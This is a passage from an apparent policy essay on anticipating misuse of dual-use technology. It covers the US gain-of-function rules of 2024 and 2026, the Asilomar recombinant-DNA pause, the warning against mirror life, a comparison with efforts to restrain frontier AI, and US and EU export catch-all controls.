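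These experts must "expect this outcome to occur". Scientists usually design an experiment to test a hypothesis, and the guidance counts the hypothesis as an expectation. An investigator who tests whether a mutation helps a virus spread has therefore anticipated that it might, even if she thinks it probably doesn't. She may also look at the results of similar experiments.

A result counts as expected if it has a "non-trivial likelihood", even if it is not the most likely one. In the guidance's example, experts think a change to a pandemic influenza virus will most likely weaken it but could make it spread better. The experiment must go to the highest level of review, because the less likely result has a real chance of occurring and would be very dangerous if the virus escaped.

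The definition excludes results that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Almost any experiment could conceivably produce a surprising mutation, and the government wanted reviewers to spend their time on the worst risks. If an excluded result occurs anyway, the investigator should stop and report it.

The guidance gives no percentages, but it shows that whether a pathogen has pandemic potential can change with circumstances. The original strain of SARS-CoV-2 had pandemic potential in early 2020, when hardly anyone was immune and no vaccine existed, but by May 2024 it no longer did. Natural Ebola virus didn't qualify either, even though it often killed more than 30 per cent of patients, because none of its outbreaks had become a pandemic. An experiment that made Ebola spread more easily could produce a virus with pandemic potential.

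So far the investigator has predicted only the biology. Foreseeing misuse also requires asking what a hostile person could do with the result, and under the 2024 guidance a review panel at the investigator's institution did this. The panel considered how someone might misuse the knowledge or product, how much skill and equipment they would need, and whether they could do it soon. It also considered who would have access to the results, how much was already public, whether the work exposed a weakness in vaccines or other defences, and how bad the consequences might be. The guidance expected the panel and the investigator to be well placed to judge the technical questions, which is reasonable for equipment but less so for intentions. It encouraged panels to consult local security offices about wider threats.

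### The same words in a stricter policy

The 2026 policy repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word, but attaches it to the phrase "has the potential". It also adds a separate test for work the government refuses to fund at all.

| Wording in the 2026 policy | What follows | Is the likelihood defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed result | No federal funding | No |
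| Research "could potentially result in" a listed result | Funding only after independent federal review | No |
| Research "has the potential" to fall into the reviewed group | An investigator already under way should halt and report | Yes, by the 2024 test |

To fall in either of the first two rows, research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or large farming losses. The policy calls research in the first row dangerous gain-of-function research. Seven results can bring work into either row, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these results appeared in the Fink report. The first row also covers the creation of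 mirror organisms, cells built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has yet made.

"Substantial risk" presumably means more than "non-trivial likelihood", since it leads to a ban rather than a review, but how much more is unclear. If the second row is read literally, almost any change to a virus "could potentially" make it spread better, including the highly unlikely cases that the 2024 definition excludes. The drafters may have meant the two phrases to mean the same thing, but they defined only one of them.

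The government also dropped the lists of microbes on which earlier policies had mainly relied. The term "biological agent" now covers any microbe or infectious material that can harm a person, animal or plant, or spoil food, water or equipment. There was a good reason for the change, since even the 2024 guidance acknowledged that it is hard to anticipate every dangerous project and that some would involve unlisted agents. But with a list, a scientist working on an unlisted organism could usually conclude that the policy did not apply. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm summary on Mondaq, notes that institutions must now evaluate all their life sciences research, whether or not anyone thinks it risky.

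Misuse is less prominent in the 2026 policy than in those of 2012, 2014 and 2024, which all used the category "dual use research of concern" to cover knowledge and products that someone could misapply to do harm. The main test is now whether the agent itself becomes more dangerous. The 2026 policy still covers misuse through its definition of serious consequences, which includes an "information hazard", and through a bare instruction to consider "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." risks.

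### The duties in order

Suppose a virologist wants to know why a bird flu virus binds poorly to human airway cells. She plans to change one of its surface proteins and see what happens. Most of her colleagues expect the changed virus to grow badly, but a few think it might bind better.

Before applying for a federal grant, she must, like every applicant for federal life sciences money, decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. She should probably declare it as potential gain-of-function research, because a few experts take the dangerous result seriously.

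She then takes it to an institutional review entity, a panel of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no stake in it. Together they prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which must be submitted before the application. Another official at the university certifies that the application is accurate.

If the funding agency likes the proposal, the virologist and the panel write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to limit the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that it cannot become the banned kind. For example, she might use a harmless particle that carries the surface protein but can't reproduce. The plan must also cover matters such as computer security, access to the laboratory and what to tell journals before submitting a paper.

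A single review body for the whole federal government then examines the file and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. The policy calls this body independent, but the agencies that fund the research are to set it up and make the final decision. In an emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, officials can ask for a review within 30 days, provided the potential benefits exceed the risks.

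Suppose instead that she had attested that her project raised no concern. The funding agency would read her statement, and the review body "may" also audit up to 25 per cent of such negative attestations each year. It could audit none and still comply. If a hundred negative attestations were wrong in one year and the body audited the full 25 per cent at random, about 75 of the wrong ones would go unaudited.

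The duty continues once the work begins. The university panel checks at least once a year that the biologist is following the plan. If the risk increases, she should stop and notify the university and the agency. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, she must stop at once and notify them within 24 hours. This part of the duty seems sounder than the duty to forecast, because the virus now exists and she can measure what it does.

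The harshest penalty is for failure to "recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous research. The investigator and the university can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences money for up to five years. Suppose an investigator's virus grows a little better than expected in one dish and she takes this for noise. A year later, another laboratory shows that the virus had changed in a dangerous way. The policy doesn't say whether she is safe if most competent virologists would have made the same mistake. The penalty is discretionary, so an agency could excuse her, but she has no assurance that it will. The policy also gives scientists a reason not to measure how well a virus spreads, because they would then have less to recognise.

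Dishonesty can also expose institutions to the False Claims Act, because grants must now state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge. Signing an attestation without reading the proposal might meet that standard, though making an honest forecast that turns out wrong should not.

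### Designing a virus on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to develop software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Our virologist may use an AI model to suggest a thousand changed surface proteins. Once a research proposal includes making one of them in a laboratory, the rules apply to the agent she plans to make.

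Exempting computational work from misuse assessment until laboratory work begins postpones the assessment until after misuse of the information could begin. The file may be the part that a hostile person lacks, and its author can't recall it once it is public. The exemption also leaves out the person best placed to make the assessment if she designs but never builds. There is still a sensible case for it. A sequence in a file doesn't infect anyone, most computer designs fail when someone builds them, and the same methods help researchers design vaccines. A rule covering every computation would also reach thousands of people who never handle a microbe.

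The White House science office plans to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, but this does not yet commit it to any rule. In a *Nature* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that dual-use policies reflect the new risks from AI while acknowledging the wider benefits of modifying viruses.

### Small chances of very large harm

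A test based on likelihood can go wrong when the possible harms differ greatly in size. Suppose one experiment has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to ten million deaths and another has a 20 per cent chance of leading to ten deaths. Multiplying the chance by the harm gives 10,000 expected deaths for the first and 2 for the second. The first would remain worse on this measure until its chance of leading to those deaths fell to one in five million.

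A reviewer applying the 2024 definition might still exclude the first experiment because its harm is technically possible but highly unlikely. The second experiment's harm clearly has a non-trivial likelihood, but ten deaths may be too few to count as a significant consequence for society. Likelihood and severity are separate thresholds, and reviewers do not have to multiply them. Both experiments could therefore go ahead without special review, even though one has five thousand times as many expected deaths as the other.

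Whether a 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic triggers review depends on how that chance arises. The test concerns the result of the experiment, but a pandemic also requires an escape, a theft or a deliberate release. Suppose an experiment has a 20 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible virus, which would then have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting out and killing ten million people. The overall chance is 0.1 per cent, and the experiment plainly needs review because the dangerous result is quite likely in the laboratory. If the virus had only a 0.1 per cent chance of arising but was certain to get out and kill as many people, the expected deaths would be the same, but the experiment might not be reviewed.

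Defenders of the likelihood test can reply that these numbers are mostly invented. Before an experiment, nobody can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, yet the expected deaths differ by a factor of ten. A reviewer who took every imaginable catastrophe seriously would have to review nearly everything. This is a fair objection to putting the multiplication into a rule, but it doesn't justify using the same threshold for every harm. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the care a state owes rises with both the probability and the severity of harm. A funding agency could similarly accept a lower likelihood as enough for review when the worst result is a pandemic. The influenza example in the 2024 guidance suggests a similar approach, since it mentions the high consequences of an escape. The loose phrase "could potentially" in the 2026 policy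 might also cover such cases, perhaps unintentionally.

### How the assessment counts benefits

Both policies require institutions to assess benefits as well as risks. Under the 2024 rules, risky work could go ahead if the funding agency decided that its potential benefits justified its potential risks. The 2026 policy holds that in some clear cases the benefits don't justify the risks, and that no one anywhere should do that research. For work in the reviewed group, the federal body still receives the risk-benefit assessment, but its main job is to make sure that the experiment isn't of the banned kind.

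A footnote to the definition of banned research leaves it unclear whether benefits can exempt a project that otherwise meets the definition. According to the footnote, some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible negative consequences. This could mean that a large enough benefit takes a project out of the banned category, which would make the ban a harm-benefit test after all. It could also mean only that reviewers should consider benefits where the policy already allows them to. The difference could decide whether some vaccine research gets funded.

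The policy sets no likelihood standard for benefits. An investigator must ask what experts would expect of the dangerous result, but she can apparently claim a future vaccine without showing that experts expect one. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research, complains that the research's benefits "have not been well articulated" and that the government's own biosecurity advisers described them as things that may be possible one day. The complaint has some force. Supporters of the ferret experiments said that knowing the dangerous mutations would help health agencies spot them in wild birds, but this depended on enough countries sequencing enough viruses quickly enough to act.

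A better assessment would examine the benefits as closely as the risks, including how likely the benefits are, who would receive them, and whether a safer experiment could produce them. On the invented figures above, the first experiment would have to save more than 10,000 lives in expectation, beyond those that a safer method could save. The benefits of basic research are often impossible to foresee in this much detail, and a strict test would reject work whose value appears only decades later. But if the assessment leaves the benefits vague, an enthusiastic applicant and a hostile reviewer can reach opposite conclusions from the same file.

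### Too broad or too weak?

The government says it wants to stop the research that poses the greatest risk to national security while keeping American leadership in biotechnology and the ability to respond to outbreaks. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes an objection from the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would impede the response to future outbreaks. The society's strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safe facilities and training.

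Before a new antiviral drug reaches patients, developers commonly grow the virus in its presence to see how easily the virus becomes resistant. These experiments can produce one of the seven listed results, resistance to treatment. Under the 2024 guidance, work on antivirals was not typically subject to the highest level of review unless the resistant virus was likely to have enhanced pandemic potential. The 2026 policy does not list ordinary exceptions like this one, though it states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. A cautious university lawyer may want a firmer assurance before letting the experiment begin.

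Others find the policy too weak. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender, describes a *New York Times* essay in which the molecular biologist Alina Chan calls for a regulator independent of both the scientists and their funders to set and enforce a binding standard. Under the 2026 policy, the researcher makes the first judgement and the funding agency makes the final one. The policy also leaves a gap for private research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any dangerous gain-of-function research they do with other funds, but those without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all such research.

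These criticisms can both be right, because the policy covers a wide range of federally funded biology but very little biology funded in other ways. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for its clarity but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The new policy improves on this with annual public reports from the review body. Lipsitch is less sure about the rest of it, and says the ways the government could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

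Implementation is now late, as far as the public record shows. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave 90 days from 20 July to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, so the deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026. No announcement of either had come to light by the second deadline, and neither is mentioned in the entry on the policy in a newsletter that the law firm Jones Day (2026) published that day. The timetable is unclear, though, because the policy also gives agencies 180 days for implementation guidance, which would run to 16 January 2027. NIH did publish a draft biosafety policy in August, but its *Request for Comment* (2026) concerns the replacement of its older laboratory guidelines.

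Because of the delay, projects that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until the new procedures exist, including any that an expert panel would have approved. Other scientists have a definition to apply, but no one can yet tell them what "substantial risk" means.

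## Has a dangerous technology been restrained before it existed?

Biologists have twice tried to hold back work because of dangers nobody had yet seen. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), and later resumed them under strict rules. The feared hazards did not appear. In 2024 a group of scientists asked that nobody ever create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Nobody can check that warning because mirror life does not exist yet.

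### The pause of 1974

In June 1971, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg about Berg's plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack was alarmed because SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably and might also cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to friends and dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

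Two years later, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described methods that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until an international meeting could discuss them. The letter had no legal force. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recalled that many scientists disliked it but that all of them complied.

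### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had very little data, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They recommended letting most recombinant DNA work go ahead, with containment as strict as the estimated risk required, and revising both the risk estimates and the containment as knowledge improved.

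| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but nothing suggests that it is more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened host bacteria |
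| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested hosts |

The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. They included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Suppose a biologist in 1975 wanted to copy an unknown stretch of monkey DNA in *E. coli*. The DNA might contain a virus, so she had to use a moderate-risk laboratory and a host that could barely survive outside it. Once she had purified the DNA, learned what it did and judged it harmless, she could move to a low-risk laboratory and use ordinary materials. Her obligations changed as she learned more, so she did not have to predict the risk correctly at the start. Berg and colleagues stated that nobody could foresee the full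 range of future experiments, and they proposed annual meetings to reassess the risks.

The designers of the weakened host, the most inventive part of the scheme, expected it to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. The host proved hardier than they believed, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI. That mistake could have mattered a great deal if the organisms had been dangerous.

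### The slow relaxation

In June 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed Guidelines for the laboratories it funded. In its announcement, NIH (1976) acknowledged that the Guidelines were stricter than the scientists had proposed and described the expected benefits of the research, including microbes that would make medicines and a better understanding of hereditary defects. Other federal agencies adopted the Guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

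The NIH Guidelines needed revision within six months. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, explained why in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH had also issued the Guidelines without a procedure for changing them. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while officials dealt with lawsuits, an environmental impact statement and a dozen bills in Congress.

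A revised version of the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA research took effect in January 1979 and included a procedure for further changes. NIH then loosened the rules quickly. Johnson (1982) describes the changes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used as the host in about 80 per cent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. Some scientists wanted to make the Guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them binding on institutions with NIH funding.

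Researchers at Asilomar overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA and expected its benefits too soon. By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. Working with genes was also harder than the researchers had thought, and hormones, vaccines and other treatments began to arrive steadily only in the mid-1980s.

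This doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake. Grace points out that someone can reasonably take precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely, and she found scientists still divided over whether their predecessors should have known better. The pause itself delayed work by about seven months. Freezing the Guidelines did more harm, which NIH could have avoided by writing a revision procedure in 1976. The rules also had a lasting benefit that did not depend on the feared hazards, because newcomers from other fields, whose habits had shocked experienced microbiologists, learned safe handling from them.

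### What Asilomar left out

The organisers excluded deliberate misuse. David Baltimore, one of them, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting was not designed to address this. A working group had drafted a statement urging an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out because, Baltimore explained, participants disagreed about whether it infringed the freedom of inquiry. Cobb adds that the Soviet Union had already started FERMENT, a weapons programme using recombinant DNA.

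The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting, and in 1980 the parties confirmed that it covered the new methods. Johnson reports that NIH's advisers cited the treaty two years later when they declined to add a weapons ban to the Guidelines. Formally, the treaty left Asilomar little to add. But the Soviet programme continued despite the treaty, and a voluntary pause could restrain only people who were willing to join it. Sources disagree about how much the new methods helped weapon makers. Cobb says that the Soviet Union applied them successfully, whereas Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms were still the more promising weapons.

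Critics also object to who made the decisions. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Nobody came from Science for the People, a radical group opposed to genetic engineering, and one organiser said that most people threw away its written submission. WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* reports that the lawyers present warned the scientists that if they did not act, less sympathetic outsiders would. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's view that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest as both funder and regulator. In an anniversary speech reported in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos describes three competing memories of Asilomar: a model of responsible self-government,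 a needless disruption of science, and an "elitist, exclusionary and self-serving" attempt to escape regulation.

Berg and Singer reply that the ethical and legal questions were left out deliberately, because time was short and the applications were speculative. They also credit the public debate with winning support for a measured approach and averting restrictive laws. The rules that followed were stricter than the hazards warranted, so self-interest did not make them lax. But it probably narrowed the discussion, since the participants examined accidents in experiments they wanted to do and neglected what an army or a company might do with the results.

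### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Living things mainly use one form of each, with left-handed building blocks in proteins and right-handed ones in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. As far as anyone knows, no such bacterium has ever occurred in nature.

Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 other scientists gave the warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024). Some of them had spent years working towards mirror organisms. Their main fear is that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, other animals and plants. An immune system recognises a germ largely by the shapes of its molecules and destroys it with enzymes that fit those shapes, and both steps might fail against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that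 keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. James Smith, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a mirror bacterium would only have to grow to do harm.

Two of the authors estimated in Think Global Health that mirror organisms were 10 to 30 years away. Smith cited estimates that creating them would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. The authors asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They wanted no exception for organisms with built-in safeguards.

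This goes much further than Asilomar, which allowed most work to proceed behind barriers. In an example from Grace, an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions halve the rate. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Containment is a good remedy for harms that people can survive and learn from, and the authors doubt that mirror bacteria would cause that kind of harm.

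### The case against restrictions

Sceptics can cite the history of recombinant DNA. In the 1970s the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that altered organisms should be at a disadvantage in nature and so pose little danger to the public, and he turned out to be right. A mirror bacterium would have an additional handicap, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. A counterargument is that some nutrients have no handedness, and bacteria can live on them. How well a mirror bacterium would live on them outside a laboratory is uncertain, and the most direct test would be to make one.

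Other scientists worry more about losing access to mirror molecules than to mirror organisms. Enzymes in the body struggle to break down mirror-image proteins, so drugs made from them could last longer. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended such research against calls to stop it, and regards a complete mirror organism as a distant prospect. The 2024 paper did not call for a ban on mirror molecules. The difficult case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror-image ribosome could produce useful drugs in quantity, but it is also one of the main parts still needed to build a mirror cell. Stopping research before the ribosome would be safer than stopping before the cell, but would sacrifice more potential medicines.

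During 2025 scientists discussed the warning at several meetings. A workshop on biosafety and biosecurity prompted a commentary by Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*. In July 2026 the U.S. government included mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous research, in a footnote that does not mention mirror molecules. The ban also covers work that seeks a forbidden result without achieving it, so a biologist building a mirror ribosome would be wise to explain its purpose.

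### What made restraint possible

Mirror life, unlike recombinant DNA, is being restrained before it exists. Scientists could already recombine DNA in 1974, when they held back a set of experiments. They have given up little so far by abstaining from mirror life, because nobody can make it yet. The agreement will be harder to keep if the price falls to what a single university can afford.

Both efforts depended on a small number of people. By 1974 the technique was easy, but the signatories of Berg's letter included many of the leading figures in the field, and most American researchers relied on public grants. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies and the size of the field among the factors that seemed to matter. The cost of creating mirror life also limits who could attempt it, since few organisations could pay and a refusal by the large funders would remove most of them.

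It also helped that scientists could recognise what they were supposed to avoid. A biologist in 1974 could tell from the letter whether her experiment was on the list. "Do not build a mirror cell" is clearer still, even if people disagree about the steps leading up to it. If the instruction had been to avoid dangerous biology, every laboratory would have had to decide for itself what was dangerous.

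Recombinant DNA and mirror cells differ most in their benefits. Recombinant DNA offered things that often had no other practical source, such as human insulin in large amounts. A permanent ban would have given up a great deal, so the scientists asked only for a pause. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so a lasting ban on the cell is much easier to accept.

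### Does frontier AI share these features?

Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to prevent harm from advanced AI. She found the risks about equally hard to reason about, and people could not safely learn by letting disasters happen in either case. She judged AI the more novel problem. The largest differences were in who led the efforts and how near the dangers were. Eminent biologists led the action on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led the action on AI. Asilomar also dealt with immediate experiments rather than dangers fifteen or more years away.

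Those two differences have shrunk since 2015. Several of the best-known AI researchers now warn about the technology, and many of the dangers they describe concern existing systems or the next ones. AI shares only some of the features that made restraint workable in biology. Like creating mirror life, training a frontier model costs so much that few can do it. A very large training run is also easy to define, but its results are unknown until testing, so a developer cannot avoid one step known to be dangerous and safely continue with the rest. The benefits are also harder to separate from the dangers, because the same general skill may make a model useful to both a chemist and a poisoner.

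In March 2023 an open letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, signed it. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Most of the letter's signatories had no frontier training run to stop, whereas Berg and his co-signatories had asked for a halt to experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do.

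## What must an exporter foresee about the buyer?

Export control mostly leaves people free to develop a technology but regulates who may receive it. Governments list the dual-use items that need an export licence, usually defining them by technical measurements. American rules, for example, list certain fermenters that hold twenty litres or more. Since nobody can list an item before recognising its danger, the United States and the European Union also have catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when the buyer means to use them for certain purposes. These resemble the purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, except that the exporter has to judge somebody else's purpose.

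### What counts as knowledge

The main American catch-all controls are in *Part 744*, a set of rules issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. They prohibit unlicensed exports for certain nuclear, missile, chemical weapons and biological weapons activities. Other sections restrict sales to organisations on a published Entity List and, according to the bureau's *Control Policy* (2024), sales of microprocessors for military uses. The bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added controls on some uses by foreign military intelligence services, which became important for AI in 2026.

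Many of these controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on NYU's compliance blog, quotes the regulations' definition of knowledge, which includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government may infer awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning others, so an exporter can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed changing the definition, but it relied on almost the same words in a 2025 settlement.

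The regulations give no percentage for "high probability", but the threshold must be well above the "non-trivial likelihood" that triggers review of biological research. An exporter who sees a one-in-ten chance that a buyer will pass a machine to a missile programme can probably ship the machine.

### Warning signs

The bureau's guidance describes warning signs, known as red flags, such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for or who refuses the installation and training that customers usually want. The exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless a red flag appears. It then has to inquire, and if the answers don't resolve the concern, it should hold the shipment or apply for a licence.

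Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, ignored such signs. In July 2025 it pleaded guilty and reached a $140 million resolution with the government over exports to China. China's National University of Defense Technology had been on the Entity List since 2015, but Cadence kept supplying it through a buyer called Central South CAD Center. According to NYU, the buyer's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Cadence's technical staff installed hardware at the university's sites, and its finance staff could find no internet presence or credit history for the buyer.

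The government combined what employees in different departments knew and attributed all of it to Cadence. It did not allege that the company's only export control officer knew any of it. In 2019 Cadence had asked the buyer for a letter confirming that no forbidden use or user was involved, but the company was still penalized.

The Cadence case depended on a fact that already existed, the buyer's identity. Evidence about what an honest buyer might do in three years, or who might steal from it, is much harder to find. The knowledge standard therefore works better as a duty not to ignore evidence than as a duty to forecast.

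### "Is informed" letters

A government may know things about a buyer that no exporter could discover. By sending an "is informed" letter, it can require a named company to get a licence for exports that would otherwise need none. BXA, the predecessor of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, already had this power under its 2001 rules. They let officials notify one exporter, or all exporters by amending the regulations, when they saw an "unacceptable risk" that specified items would go to a forbidden nuclear use.

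Unacceptable risk can be a much lower standard than high probability, because even a small chance may be unacceptable if the harm is great enough. The government's letters can therefore cover cases that the exporter's own test leaves out. The government can also issue them quickly, because it need not consult the public first. In August 2022 it used them to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, weeks before it published a general rule.

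### Selling a ten-litre fermenter

Suppose a company in Ohio receives an order for a ten-litre fermenter from a foreign brewery, which says it wants to grow yeast. The machine is too small to be on the export control list, the country is not under an embargo, and nothing about the order looks odd. The company may ship the fermenter without a licence or further investigation. If the brewery turns out to be a front for a biological weapons programme, the company has not broken the end-use control, because it had no knowledge of the programme.

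Now suppose the brewery wants the fermenter delivered to a military institute and refuses any help with installation. The exporter then has a duty to find out why a brewery needs a machine there. After the Cadence case, a signed promise to make only beer would probably not be enough. If the exporter still can't explain the order, it should cancel it or apply for a licence. If it applies, officials who can consult the intelligence agencies will make the judgement.

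In a third version, the order looks ordinary, but an intelligence agency has intercepted a message about the brewery's real purpose. Only the state can foresee the misuse, so the bureau has to decide whether to send the company a notice. Once the company receives the notice, the export may not proceed without a licence, even if the crate is already at sea, according to GlobalSpec's *Control Policy* (2023), a copy of the rules.

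If the bureau doesn't write to the exporter, the exporter does nothing wrong by shipping the fermenter. Under the regulations, officials "may" inform an exporter, but they have no duty to do so and the state faces no penalty if they don't. Any duty on the state has to come from elsewhere, such as UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

### The European version

Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 covers unlisted items that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. It also covers items that may be intended for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods previously exported illegally from a member state. The EU and the United States differ most in what happens when the exporter itself discovers one of these uses.

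| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities inform the exporter of the risk | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter needs an authorisation |
| The exporter is aware of the forbidden use | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require an authorisation |
| The exporter only suspects it | Red flags call for inquiry, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge | A member state's law may require an authorisation |

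A Dutch company that received the suspicious brewery order would report what it had learned and wait for a decision. This leaves more of the judgement to the state, which seems right because a company has no intelligence service. But authorities in 27 countries may read the same facts differently, and their laws differ on how much suspicion is enough.

Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter must notify the authorities if it is aware of such a use "according to its due diligence findings". This wording implies that the exporter has made checks, but the article does not specify them. Under Article 9, member states may also control other unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for advanced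 chip-making machines.

### Listing technologies before they mature

Congress tried to build more foresight into the American lists themselves with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1758 requires a continuing process across government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and requires the Commerce Department to control them. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

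In November 2018 the department asked for comments on fourteen broad fields, including AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. The controls that followed were much narrower. In October 2020 the bureau announced six, covering items such as digital forensics tools and suborbital craft. In 2021 it added software for machines that build genetic material from digital sequences, and in 2022 it added two semiconductor materials and software for designing advanced chips. It also stopped labeling each technology as emerging or foundational, a distinction that had proved hard to draw.

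Staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained in 2021 that the department had failed to carry out its responsibilities under the Act. The October 2020 items had already passed through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty countries that coordinates export controls by consensus, so the new mandate added little foresight for those items. Still, there are good reasons to be slow to list a technology. If only one country restricts it, buyers may buy it from other countries. A listing also needs a measurable feature, such as speed or size, and engineers may not yet agree on which feature of a young technology matters.

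### The rule on model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer's permission. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet.

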